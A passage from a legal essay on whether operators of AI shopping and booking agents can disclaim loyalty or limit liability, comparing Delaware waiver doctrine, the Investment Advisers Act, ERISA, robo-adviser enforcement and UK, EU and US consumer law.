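Investors in a corporation can also make private agreements with each other, and Laster's decision in *New Enterprise Associates 14 v. Rich* (2023) concerned one such agreement. Several venture capital funds had put almost $39 million into Fugue, a cloud security startup. After Fugue failed to find a buyer, it raised about $8 million in 2021 from a group led by George Rich, who insisted on new terms. The funds had to support any sale of the company that met eight conditions and was approved by the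 board and the new investors. They also promised not to sue over such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty.

A potential buyer contacted Fugue within months. Fugue's two independent directors then resigned, and the three who remained, including Rich, approved the sale of more shares at the old price. Rich and another director bought some of those shares. The board also granted large stock options to all three. Fugue was sold for $120 million in cash. The funds sued, alleging that the directors had enriched themselves at the other stockholders' expense, and the directors replied that the funds had promised not to sue.

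Laster rejected the argument that loyalty is too important for anyone to promise not to sue over it, and he set out a two-step test for such promises. The first step requires the promise to concern a specific transaction, described about as precisely as agency or trust law would require for advance consent. A promise never to sue for any breach of fiduciary duty would fail this step. The funds' promise passed because it covered only a sale that met the eight conditions, including that everyone holding the same class of shares would receive the same payment.

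Second, the person relying on the promise has to show that enforcing it is reasonable. Laster considered whether the funds had really agreed to a written contract, whether the promise was clear, whether they understood its consequences, whether they could have refused, and whether they got something in return. Every factor supported enforcing the promise against them. The promise followed a model form from the venture capital industry's trade association, and the funds were large enough to have blocked the deal. In return for signing, they got a new investor willing to put money into a company they no longer wanted to fund.

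Even so, Laster refused to dismiss the funds' claims, because they had alleged facts suggesting that the directors might have acted in bad faith. He held that no contract of this kind can excuse intentional harm, however carefully the parties negotiate it. That limit comes from ordinary contract law, not company law. The promise did protect the directors from claims of carelessness. It also protected them if they had benefited themselves while honestly believing that the company would not suffer, or even while recklessly disregarding whether it would.

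Delaware is more permissive on that last point than England, where a clause cannot excuse a trustee's reckless indifference. But Laster allowed a promise not to sue only for experienced investors who knew what they were giving up. He expected courts to be deeply skeptical of the same promise in an employee's stock grant, or in any agreement binding ordinary retail stockholders. He compared it to a promise not to work for a competitor, which can be sensible between businesses but abusive in a standard employment contract. He thought a promise not to sue deserved even closer scrutiny, because people need access to the courts to protect all their other rights.

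An operator's standard terms would do badly under this test. "You release us from all claims arising from the agent's actions" describes no transaction, so it fails at the first step. A narrower term about commissions might pass, but users do not negotiate, rarely have a lawyer, and usually cannot reject one clause and keep the product. The operator could argue that users who pay nothing get a service in return, but that is only one factor, and most of the others would count against the operator.

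In *Altor Bioscience* (2019), another Delaware case, two former directors had given a five-year promise not to sue in exchange for stock options and other benefits. The court enforced the promise, partly because other stockholders could still bring the claim against the company's leaders. Laster warned against reading the decision to mean that one remaining claimant is always enough. A shopping agent's waiver may be harder to enforce, because if every user accepts the same terms, no one is left to bring the claim.

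The rule about intentional harm is also useful to users because Delaware courts apply it to ordinary commercial contracts, and it does not depend on investors or shares. But it requires a wrong that the law recognizes. If an operator successfully denies that it owes loyalty, it may break no duty by preferring a seller that pays commission, and the user would have to prove another wrong, such as fraud.

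### The investment adviser's duty

The Investment Advisers Act, a federal statute from 1940, lets the parties decide much less by contract. Section 206(2) makes it unlawful for an adviser to do anything that "operates as a fraud or deceit upon any client or prospective client." The US Supreme Court read the Act in 1963 as recognizing that advisers are fiduciaries, although the section does not use that word. An adviser can break section 206(2) through negligence, without intending to deceive anyone.

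Section 215(a), as quoted by SmartAsset, a personal finance website, voids any provision "binding any person to waive compliance" with the Act, even if the client signs it willingly.

In June 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, issued an interpretation explaining how an adviser's duty relates to the contract with the client. The duty has two parts, care and loyalty, and a memo by FindKnowDo (2019) summarizes the second as requiring an adviser to "eliminate or make full and fair disclosure of all conflicts of interest". The client and the adviser can agree to limit the adviser's work, for example to a single retirement account, and the duty then covers only that work. But however sophisticated the client is, an adviser may not use certain terms, including a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary and a blanket waiver of all conflicts of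 interest (SEC, 2019).

An adviser therefore cannot use the clause that worked for Citigroup in Australia, which denied any fiduciary relationship. If similar rules covered shopping agents, an operator could still limit its agent to electronics, or to sellers that deliver within a week. It could also keep a commission if it fully disclosed the conflict and the user gave informed consent. But it could not offer to choose and buy things for people under terms that denied it was their fiduciary.

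### Hedge clauses

Lawyers call a term that limits an adviser's liability a hedge clause. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Prunes Use of Hedge Clauses* traces the SEC's guidance on these clauses back to a 1951 opinion by the agency's general counsel. SEC staff were fairly permissive in a 2007 letter to the firm Heitman Capital, which allowed for some hedge clauses depending on the circumstances, but the SEC withdrew the letter in 2019. It now sees "few (if any) circumstances" in which an adviser can use a hedge clause with a retail client if the clause claims to remove liability that the client cannot legally waive.

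The SEC objects to the clause because it misleads clients. A client who loses money may read the contract, conclude that they have no claim, and never speak to a lawyer. The clause then shields the adviser from a claim even though a court would not have enforced it. On this view, the adviser breaks the law by putting the clause in the contract, even if it never invokes the clause against anyone.

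The SEC has brought several cases on this basis. In January 2022 it settled with Comprehensive Capital Management over the hedge clause in its agreements with retail clients. In September 2024 it settled with ClearPath Capital Partners, which had used such clauses in both advisory contracts and private fund agreements. Carlton Fields' *Investment Adviser Hedge Clauses* notes that the ClearPath order quoted the 2019 interpretation. Private funds are often partnerships or LLCs, so the case is a problem for anyone who relies on Delaware's freedom of contract. A fund's agreement may validly remove duties under state law and still mislead investors about their rights under federal law.

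A more recent case shows that careful drafting does little to protect an adviser. The SEC's *In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC* (2026) concerned two firms under common ownership, most of whose clients were retail investors. One of their clauses excluded liability for everything except willful misfeasance, bad faith, gross negligence and reckless disregard of the firms' obligations. The clause also said that it did not waive the client's rights under securities law or the federal pension statute. The SEC found that the agreement, read as a whole, could still mislead clients into not using their rights.

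That finding would be uncomfortable for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose American terms rely on similar wording. A lawyer can work out from such a sentence which rights survive, but it helps a client only if they already know those rights.

FamilyWealth's agreements also once required clients to cover losses the firms incurred through their own negligence, and even intentional misconduct. The firms dropped that term in 2024, after an SEC examination, but kept the limits on liability until the end of that year. Meanwhile, one firm's compliance manual stated that its agreements did "not contain any hedge clauses".

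These orders are limited evidence of what the law requires. The firms settled without admitting the findings, and no court decided whether the SEC was right. McDermott's *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement* notes that the SEC did not claim that FamilyWealth's clause had misled anyone. That would be hard to prove, since the harm consists of complaints that people never made. But the SEC has kept its position under different leadership, and Akin's *Hedge Clauses in Focus* notes that the order came when the agency was bringing fewer cases than usual.

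The penalties are also small. Akin puts the total for the two FamilyWealth firms at $150,000, which also covered three other kinds of violation. The firms together managed about $527 million, so the penalty was less than $3 for every $10,000 of their clients' money. The penalty went to the US Treasury, and the clients received a revised agreement to sign.

In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a client can ask a court to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and return the fees, but cannot sue for damages under section 206. Damages claims generally depend on state law. The Act therefore gives advisers a duty that clients cannot waive, but leaves most of the enforcement to a regulator. Under a similar law, the wrong-dates traveler might get the $96 subscription refunded and see the operator fined, but not recover the $3,000.

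### Pension fiduciaries

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which Genasci Smith and colleagues took as a model for AI agents, combines a ban on waivers with a right to compensation. Section 410 voids any agreement to relieve a pension plan's fiduciary of responsibility or liability for its duties under the statute, even if the clause is clear and everyone involved understood it. Under section 409, a fiduciary who breaches a duty must repay the plan's losses and hand over any profit made by using the plan's assets. In the $450 purchase, a rule like this would cover both the user's $25 loss and the operator's $20 gain.

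Section 410 does allow insurance. A fiduciary can buy its own policy, and so can an employer on its behalf. If the plan pays for the policy, the insurer must be able to recover the money from the fiduciary who committed the breach, so that members do not pay to protect the person who harmed them. Insurance partly addresses the concern of operators who say they need to limit their liability because they cannot predict what their agents will do. The law can forbid them to pass the loss to users and still let them pass it to an insurer, although that works only if insurers will sell the cover.

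A firm can still reduce its liability under ERISA by doing less. The duty covers only the functions a firm performs, so a company that keeps records and has no say over investments may owe no fiduciary duty for bad ones. Under a similar rule, an AI operator could have its agent list offers and leave the choice to the user. The product would be less useful, but the agent would do only what the operator was willing to answer for.

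### Automated investment advisers

Automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, are the closest working precedent for a loyal AI agent. A customer answers questions online about age, income and attitude to risk. Software then chooses a portfolio and rebalances it, often without any human looking at the account. The companies that run these services register with the SEC and owe their customers the same fiduciary duty as a human adviser. They cannot avoid this duty by describing the service as a software tool.

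Some services have been careless despite the duty. In November 2021, SEC staff reported on their examinations of firms that give investment advice electronically. Nearly all the firms had received a letter listing deficiencies. Some based their advice on very few facts about the client. Others lacked adequate procedures for checking that their algorithms worked as intended or that portfolios were rebalanced as customers had been told. These failures of care are much like the one behind the wrong-dates trip. The examiners found them without waiting for a customer to notice a loss and sue.

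The SEC's 2022 case against three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab, a large American brokerage, was about loyalty. Schwab advertised that its robo-adviser charged no advisory fee. The software kept part of every customer's portfolio in cash at a Schwab bank, which lent the money out at a higher rate than it paid the customers, and Schwab kept the difference. According to the SEC, Schwab told customers that a disciplined method determined how much cash they held, while its own analysis showed that the cash would leave them worse off under most market conditions. Schwab settled for $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million of that was Schwab's gain plus interest, and the rest was a penalty.

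This closely resembles the $450 purchase. In both cases the service looks free or cheap, the software makes a choice that earns its operator money, and the customer cannot easily see what the choice costs. Suppose a customer had $50,000 with a robo-adviser that kept 10% in cash, and its bank earned two percentage points more on that cash than it paid the customer. The customer would be giving the company $100 a year but might believe the service was free, and most people would never work this out from their statements.

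In the Schwab case, the SEC looked at what the companies knew about the cash and what they told customers, so the software's lack of intentions did not complicate the case. A court could take the same approach to a shopping agent whose operator had set the ranking. The SEC did not object to the bank earning money from customers' cash as such. An adviser can have a conflict of interest if it discloses the conflict fully and fairly and the client consents.

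Robo-advisers are also evidence against the claim that software companies could not afford to be fiduciaries. Large firms have sold these services to ordinary people for years, often for a fraction of a percent of the customer's assets, under a duty that no contract can remove. But a robo-adviser's job is narrower than a general AI agent's. Most choose from a short list of funds, and a fall in the market is not a breach of duty. An agent that can book travel, negotiate a lease and cancel an insurance policy has many more ways to make an expensive mistake. The comparison therefore supports a strict rule on loyalty better than it supports unlimited liability for errors, since an undisclosed commission is the same sort of wrong whatever the agent is buying.

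### Default terms or fixed duties?

Delaware's LLC statute and the Advisers Act reflect different views of what fiduciary duties are. One view, set out in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993) by Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor, is that fiduciary duties "have no moral footing" of their own and are ordinary contract terms that the law supplies when a detailed contract would cost too much to write. Nobody can list in advance everything an investment manager should do, so the law requires the manager to be loyal and leaves a court to fill in the details. On this view, the court should choose the terms the two sides would have agreed on if bargaining took no money or effort, but it should normally enforce any different terms they actually agree on.

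John Langbein, a scholar of trust law, took a similar view of trusts in *The Contractarian Basis of the Law of Trusts* (1995). He regards a trust mainly as a deal between the settlor and the trustee, and most of trust law as terms that they can change. But in later work he defends the ban on excusing bad faith as a way of carrying out the settlor's wishes. A settlor who understood a clause excusing bad faith would hardly ever want it, so its presence suggests that the settlor did not understand it.

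Tamar Frankel accepts in *Fiduciary Duties as Default Rules* (1995) that people can waive some duties, but thinks the usual rules of contract are too weak to govern these waivers, because people who rely on a fiduciary have stopped looking out for themselves. Before they can agree to a waiver, they need a clear warning that they can no longer rely on the fiduciary in that matter, and the information to decide for themselves. Frankel would also require the bargain to be fair. Laster's test for promises not to sue and the Restatement's rule on advance consent have much in common with these requirements.

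Melanie Leslie's *Trusting Trustees* (2005) is more doubtful about waivers. Leslie argues that market forces do little to discourage bad terms, because settlors seldom understand them and beneficiaries have trouble seeing what a trustee does. She also thinks that fiduciary law works partly by shaping how trustees think they ought to behave, and that treating loyalty as a negotiable term weakens this effect. The argument also applies, though less directly, to companies that build AI agents. An engineer who believes that the company must put users first may object to a hidden "partner score", but is less likely to object if the terms already make it acceptable.

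Some of the best evidence comes from judges who have had to enforce broad waivers. *The Siren Song of Unlimited Contractual Freedom*, a chapter by Laster and Leo Strine, a former Chief Justice of Delaware, draws on their experience of LLC and partnership cases. They found little sign that investors had bargained over the agreements. Sponsors wrote these, and each was different, so investors found it hard to compare offers. Laster and Strine suggested a standard set of fiduciary duties, with room to opt out of the rules on business opportunities. In *New Enterprise Associates*, Laster cites the chapter to support the point that contractual remedies and the implied covenant have not proved to be substitutes for fiduciary duties. The chapter's evidence comes from cases that reached court, so it may overstate how often things go wrong. Still, the investors in those cases had money at stake and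 usually had access to lawyers.

### When one side clicked "accept"

Consumers who sign up for an AI agent cannot negotiate at all, so they are in a weaker position than the investors Laster and Strine had in mind. Easterbrook and Fischel would reply that individual negotiation isn't necessary. In a stock market, professional investors read the documents and push down the share price of a company with bad terms, which protects people who read nothing. This argument requires that somebody notice the term and that the price respond to it. Reviewers of AI products mostly compare abilities and subscription fees, and a commission that the operator keeps secret cannot affect the price.

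Easterbrook and Fischel's own test also works against the operator in the $450 purchase. If the user and the operator could bargain without any cost or confusion, they would not agree to the hidden commission. It gives the operator $20 and costs the user $25, so together they lose $5. Both would do better if the user paid the operator $21 to choose the cheaper seller. If a contract nevertheless permits the commission, the most likely explanation is that one of them did not know what it cost. Someone who thinks fiduciary duties are only contract terms can therefore still conclude that the user never made this bargain.

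Some commissions would pass the test. If the more expensive seller paid a $30 commission, the operator could give the user $27 and keep $3. The user would be $2 better off than with the cheaper seller, so both would gain. But the operator would have to tell the user about the arrangement and share the money, which it can do without a general waiver of loyalty.

The case for letting people waive liability is much stronger for honest mistakes. Users differ in how much protection they want, and someone who books cheap train tickets may prefer an agent that is free but comes with no promise to pay for errors. Banning such terms could raise the price or remove the product from the market. The Advisers Act and ERISA restrict waivers despite that risk, partly because the sums are large and people depend on them in old age. It is less obvious that a law should do the same for a $31 order of eggs.

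Even then, clicking "accept" is poor evidence of what a user wants unless the user had a choice of terms. An operator could offer one plan that excludes liability for booking errors and another that covers them. If expensive mistakes were rare, the second plan might cost only a few dollars more a year. A user who saw both prices and took the cheaper plan would have made the kind of choice Easterbrook and Fischel want courts to respect.

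## Consumer law on unfair terms and misleading claims

Most people who sign up for an AI agent get one set of terms and no choice of plan. Under consumer law, courts can refuse to enforce an unfair clause, and regulators can act against a company whose advertising misleads people. Neither protection depends on whether the company is a fiduciary, so both can still help a user whose operator has successfully denied owing a duty of loyalty.

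Suppose an operator advertises that its shopping agent "works only for you". According to its terms, the operator is not the user's agent or fiduciary, the user must check everything the shopping agent does, and the operator is not liable for any loss. If that exclusion fails, another clause limits the operator's liability to $100. A last clause makes the written terms the entire agreement. How much of this is enforceable depends heavily on where the user lives.

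### When an advertisement becomes a contract term

Under section 50 of the UK's *Consumer Rights Act* (2015), anything a trader says or writes to a consumer about itself or its service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to sign up or when making a later decision about the service. A user who chose the agent because the operator said it "works only for you" can therefore treat those words as a contractual promise, even if the written terms omit them.

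Section 50 does much to settle the conflict between marketing and small print, which fiduciary law leaves open. It makes a statement subject only to anything that qualified it "on the same occasion" and to changes the consumer has expressly agreed to. An operator could safely advertise an agent that "works for you, though some sellers pay us". It would find it much harder to rely on a denial in terms the user first saw a week later. If the slogan appears on the sign-up page next to a link to the terms, the operator could argue that the user received both on the same occasion, but a clause several screens down hardly qualifies the slogan in any ordinary sense.

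The user has to show that the statement mattered to them, so Mr. Johnson, the car buyer in *Hopcraft* who had read none of his documents, could not have used section 50 to enforce the promises in them. The slogan's meaning is also unclear. It might mean that the operator takes no money from sellers, or only that the agent follows nobody else's instructions. When a term is ambiguous, section 69 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* gives it the meaning most favorable to the consumer. If that rule applies to a slogan that section 50 has made a term, as seems right, the operator in the $450 purchase has broken its contract.

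The user could then claim the $25 they overpaid as damages, or ask for a lower price for the service. They would not normally get the operator's $20, because disgorgement is mainly a fiduciary remedy. The Act also lets a consumer require a trader to perform a faulty service again and bear "any necessary costs". The traveler whose trip was booked for the wrong dates might argue that these costs include a new trip. The operator would reply that its service was making the booking, not supplying the holiday. That seems the more natural reading, so the traveler would do better to claim the $3,000 as damages.

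### What a UK operator cannot exclude

Section 49 adds to every consumer service contract a promise to use reasonable care and skill. Under section 57, a clause does not bind the consumer if it excludes liability for breaking that promise or one added by section 50. A company that sells a service to a consumer therefore cannot exclude liability for ordinary carelessness, although an English trustee can exclude it even for gross negligence. The operator's blanket exclusion fails in the wrong-dates trip if the operator was careless, and in the $450 purchase if the slogan became a term of the contract.

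Trustees can often avoid limits on excluding liability by removing the duty itself. Section 57(5) blocks this, because excluding liability includes "preventing an obligation or duty arising or limiting its extent". An operator therefore cannot use a clause about checking the agent's work to excuse its own lack of care. But if the agent displays the dates clearly and waits for approval, the operator may well have taken reasonable care through that design, with or without the clause.

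The Act is more lenient about caps. Official notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* explain that a trader cannot limit its liability to less than the contract price. A $100 cap passes that test for someone who pays $96 a year. A cap of six months' fees, such as the one in Anthropic's American terms, could fail it for someone who had paid for a whole year. If the operator sold the trip itself instead of arranging it with an airline and a hotel, the price would be $3,000 and the $100 cap would fail. A cap at or above the price must also pass a separate fairness test.

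Users of free AI agents have weaker protection. Section 57 refers to "the value of any other consideration" as well as to the price, so the rules on services allow for payment in something other than money. In Scotland, however, those rules do not cover gratuitous contracts, in which the user gives nothing in return. The Act has separate rules for "digital content", meaning data produced and supplied in digital form. In *Unfair contract terms* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer regulator, considers that people who pay for digital content only with their personal data do not get most of the rights under those rules. A company that searches for goods and buys them for someone seems to provide a service, but its contract can also include digital content. The fairness test applies whether or not the user pays.

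### The fairness test

Under section 62, a term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer in a way that is "contrary to the requirement of good faith". An imbalance alone is not enough. The CMA gives the example of *ParkingEye v Beavis*, in which a motorist was charged more for overstaying in a car park than the landowner could have claimed for trespass. The UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because it was not contrary to good faith.

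Judges often ask whether a trader dealing fairly could have assumed that the consumer would agree to the term in an individual negotiation. An operator can make a decent argument that a cap on liability for honest mistakes passes this test, especially if the agent is free and the user sees each booking before it is made. It is hard to imagine a user knowingly agreeing that the operator need not pay for secretly choosing a more expensive seller.

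Several warnings in the CMA's guidance closely match the imaginary operator's terms. The CMA lists "We will not be liable for any monetary loss" among its examples of clauses unlikely to be fair. It also objects to small print that takes away a more prominent claim, terms that put a risk on consumers when the trader could better bear it, and indemnities for costs that arise through no fault of the consumer. It sees little value in phrases such as "so far as the law permits", because only a lawyer is likely to know what they mean in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar wording in their American terms.

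The entire agreement clause would give the operator little protection either. The CMA reads section 50 as prohibiting such clauses in service contracts, because they are meant to exclude statements that the law makes part of the contract.

A term that specifies the main subject matter of the contract is exempt from the fairness test, so an operator might say that preferring sellers who pay commission is what its service does. But section 64 allows the exemption only if the term is in plain language and prominent enough for an average consumer to be aware of it. The CMA cites a 2009 case against the estate agency Foxtons over commissions in its contracts with landlords. The judge held that a company must spell out a surprising and onerous term to the consumer, and that otherwise the term becomes "a trap, or a time bomb". A commission clause in an operator's small print would have the same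 problem.

A clause denying a fiduciary relationship is harder to judge, because section 57 protects the duty of care and the trader's own promises but does not mention loyalty. If the operator's conduct would otherwise make it a fiduciary, the clause leaves the user worse off than the general law would, which the CMA treats as a possible sign of imbalance. A clause like the one that protected Citigroup in its dealings with a large company might therefore fail against a consumer. If the operator would never have owed loyalty, the clause takes nothing from the user and probably stands.

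An American operator cannot avoid the UK's fairness rules by choosing another country's law if the contract has a close connection with the UK. The contract probably has that connection if the company aims its business at people in the UK. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater, for using unlawful terms. The CMA's guidance is only its interpretation of the law, and courts have the final say, but few companies would want to risk such a large fine by testing it.

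### The European Union

The UK took its fairness test from the EU's Directive 93/13 on unfair terms (1993), which still applies across the EU to terms that the consumer did not individually negotiate. Its annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately exclude or limit the consumer's legal rights when a trader performs badly or not at all, and those that stop consumers from taking legal action. The list is only a guide, so an operator could still defend a particular cap on its liability as fair.

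In *Banco Español de Crédito v Calderón Camino* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must disregard an unfair term and may not rewrite it into a fair one. A court that finds the $100 cap unfair therefore cannot replace it with a cap of $1,000. The operator would normally face whatever liability national law imposes, which could be expensive, so it has a good reason to start with a moderate cap.

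The directive sets a minimum, and member states can go further. Section 309 of the German Civil Code bars standard terms that exclude or limit liability for gross negligence. So a traveler in Germany whose operator had ignored thousands of complaints about wrong dates could probably claim the full $3,000 despite the cap.

Directive 2019/770, on digital content and digital services, deals more directly with advertising. A digital service must have the qualities that a consumer can reasonably expect, taking into account public statements that the trader or others in the supply chain have made, particularly in advertising. The trader can escape responsibility for a statement by showing one of the following:

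- it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known of it;
- by the time of the contract, someone had corrected the statement in the same way as it was made or in a comparable way;
- the statement could not have influenced the consumer's decision.

This is better for the user than the British rule, because the operator has to prove that its own slogan did not influence the user. An operator that put "works only for you" on billboards could not easily claim that a clause on its website corrected the slogan in a comparable way.

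The operator can supply a service that falls below normal expectations, but only if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short and the consumer "expressly and separately" accepts this. Accepting the terms as a whole is not enough, but ticking a separate checkbox beside "This agent may choose a more expensive seller that pays us" might be. The requirement resembles the American rule on advance consent to a conflict of interest, although it applies to companies that are not fiduciaries.

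Directive 2019/770 also covers services for which people provide personal data instead of money, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the service or to comply with the law. It therefore covers a free shopping agent if the operator uses purchase histories to sell advertising. Under Article 22, a term that takes away the consumer's rights under the directive does not bind the consumer.

Those rights let the consumer ask the trader to fix the service and, if that fails, get a price reduction or end the contract. The directive leaves damages to national law, so it does not guarantee anyone the $25 or the $3,000. Someone who uses an agent for free has no price to reduce and can do little more than end the contract. An operator might also argue that choosing a seller is a separate brokerage service, which the directive does not cover. That argument seems weak when software does all the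 work, but the directive predates shopping agents of this kind.

### Unconscionability and California's rule on willful injury

The United States has no general law on unfair terms like those in Europe. American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract or clause, but they usually require both unduly harsh terms and a flaw in how the parties made the agreement, such as surprise or unequal bargaining power. An operator's standard terms often have such a flaw because the user cannot negotiate them. But liability caps are common in American contracts, and a court may well not find one unduly harsh in a free or cheap service.

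California goes further by statute. Section 1668 of its Civil Code, from the 19th century, prohibits contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud, for "willful injury to the person or property of another", or for a violation of law. It was long unclear whether this also applied to caps on damages. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.*, a unanimous California Supreme Court held that a clause limiting damages for willful injury is as invalid as one excluding them (Liu, 2025).

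The dispute was over a barbecue sauce that New England Country Foods had sold to the grocery chain Trader Joe's since 1999 and later hired VanLaw to make. New England Country Foods alleges that, as its contract with VanLaw neared its end, VanLaw secretly promised Trader Joe's a copy of the sauce. Trader Joe's dropped New England Country Foods, VanLaw failed to reproduce the recipe, and the sauce disappeared from the shelves. New England Country Foods sued VanLaw for $6 million in lost profits and for punitive damages. The contract excluded lost profits and capped other damages at 24 months of revenue from the sauce. A federal court dismissed the case because the contract limited VanLaw's liability without removing all of it.

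Liu rejected that reasoning. He wrote that California's legislature did not mean to let people "privately negotiate how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". He also found it irrelevant that the parties were businesses that had bargained over the clause. He drew on an older case that resembles the $450 purchase. A company had sold tomato seed as an early-maturing variety, knowing that it contained late-maturing plants, and its warranty limited damages to the price of the seed. The buyers lost half a field of tomatoes. A California appeal court held that the limit did not protect the seller, and that such an agreement would have been void anyway because it is illegal to sell mislabeled seed.

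The ruling gives users limited help, because section 1668 does not stop a company from limiting its liability for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. If the operator only broke a contractual promise to work for the user, its liability cap would stand unless the user could show that the cap was unconscionable. To defeat the cap under section 1668, the user would need to prove a separate wrong, such as fraud or breach of fiduciary duty. Liu assumed, without deciding, that the fiduciary claim in the case alleged willful injury. Steptoe's *State Supreme Court year in review*, a law firm's summary, notes that the court left open whether every intentional wrong qualifies.

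So denying the fiduciary relationship may protect an operator in California more than the cap itself, because it removes one of the claims that could defeat the cap. In the UK, by contrast, the user can rely on the slogan as a contract term, and the operator cannot exclude liability for breaking that term even if the operator owes no fiduciary duty.

Fraud offers a California user another way around the cap. If the operator knew about its commissions when it advertised an agent that worked only for the user, the user could argue that the slogan tricked them into signing up. This claim is separate from a claim that the operator later broke its promise. Section 1668 also covers violations of law, which may help the user. If the slogan breaks a state law against false advertising, the operator cannot simply exclude all damages for the violation. Liu cites an appeal decision that struck down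 a clause excluding all damages claims for breach of a statute.

California courts generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence. For ordinary negligence, they apply six factors from *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), a case about a release that a hospital made its patients sign. Some of these factors could help the traveler whose booking had the wrong dates. For example, the terms are standard, and the user cannot pay extra for protection against mistakes. But another factor is whether the service is a practical necessity, and a holiday booking is much less necessary than medical care. California courts would probably enforce an exclusion for an ordinary mistake, so the traveler would bear the $3,000 loss.

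### Attacking the promise

A company can break the law with an advertisement even if every clause in its contract is valid. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove the company meant to deceive.

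Fine print rarely corrects a misleading headline, because the FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves. Reasonable people may read only the headline, and the FTC does not expect them to search the terms of service for a contradiction. An operator would find it harder to defend "works only for you" as mere sales talk than "the world's best shopping assistant". Nobody can prove which assistant is best, but "works only for you" is fairly clearly false if a commission changes the agent's choice.

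In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised its AI service as "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The final order, from early 2025, bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

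DoNotPay's claim was about what its product could do. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that the FTC has brought its AI cases against companies whose products could not do what the companies promised, and has not dealt with the conflicting incentives of the companies behind an agent. In the $450 purchase, the agent works as designed. The DoNotPay case also ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

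The FTC's 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, is closer to a false claim of loyalty. LendEDU told consumers that its rankings were objective and unbiased, but according to the FTC it sold the higher positions to the companies it ranked. It agreed to pay $350,000. An operator that says its agent "works only for you" but lets commissions decide which seller the agent picks has the same problem if that phrase is as specific as LendEDU's claim, though the operator's users never see a ranking.

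The FTC could also argue that steering is unfair, without relying on any advertisement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A $25 loss on one $450 purchase is small, but a million such purchases cost users $25 million, and the FTC can count small losses to many people as substantial. Users who never saw the cheaper offer could not reasonably have avoided the loss. Genasci Smith and colleagues see recent unfairness cases on manipulative design as a possible precedent. They add that the FTC's endorsement guidelines, which require disclosure of connections that might affect an endorsement's credibility, should in theory apply to agents. However, they find it unclear how regulators would enforce the guidelines when an agent acts by itself.

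Individual users cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act. They have to use state consumer laws, which vary, or wait for the FTC to act. Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC has found it harder to recover money for consumers the first time a company breaks the law. An order to stop using the slogan might protect future users without repaying past ones.

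### Terms that mislead

An unenforceable clause can itself be a misleading claim, since it can lead people to believe they have no rights when they do. In a June 2024 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, warned financial companies that including an unlawful or unenforceable term in a consumer contract can be deceptive, and that adding "subject to applicable law" does not fix the problem. The SEC objects to hedge clauses in investment advisers' contracts for much the same reason.

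The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Companies can no longer treat it as the agency's current view, but the statute it interpreted still prohibits deception. The CFPB's powers cover only financial products and services. They might cover an agent that moves a user's money or arranges a loan, but probably not an ordinary shopping agent merely because it buys things with a stored card.

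The idea has stronger official support in the UK, where the CMA says that using an unfair term is "inherently likely" to be an unfair commercial practice too.

### Misleading practices in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) prohibits claims that deceive, or are likely to deceive, the average consumer and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A claim can mislead through its overall presentation even if every word is accurate. The directive specifically covers false impressions about "the extent of the trader's commitments" and about the motives for a commercial practice, and the claim that an AI "works only for you" concerns both.

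A trader can also mislead by omission. It must not hide material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and hiding its commercial intent counts as an omission. The EU also bans search results that fail to disclose paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking. That ban clearly covers a shopping agent that shows the user a list of offers, but less clearly covers one that makes the purchase without showing a list. The general rule on omissions should still cover the second kind of agent.

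Since 2022, EU countries have had to let consumers harmed by an unfair practice seek compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. A user may therefore have a claim for the $25 that does not depend on the operator's terms. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar prohibitions and lets the CMA decide whether a company has broken the law and fine it without first going to court.

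### What regulators have said about AI agents

The CMA has addressed AI agents more directly than most regulators. Its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), treats a company as responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. An operator therefore could not defend itself to the CMA by blaming its model provider. The CMA also tells companies not to overstate what an AI agent can do.

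Much of that guidance concerns shops and other businesses whose agents deal with customers, but one of its examples is a service whose agent asks for a customer's preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects such a service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links it has with suppliers. The operator in the $450 purchase disclosed neither its link with the seller nor how that link affected the choice.

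On the same day, March 9, 2026, the CMA published *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". The CMA warns that companies could steer people toward more profitable products that suit them less well, and that personalization could make the steering harder to see. It considers it likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. The $450 purchase fits that description well, but this is a regulator's opinion on how general law applies to a new product, and courts don't have to agree with it.

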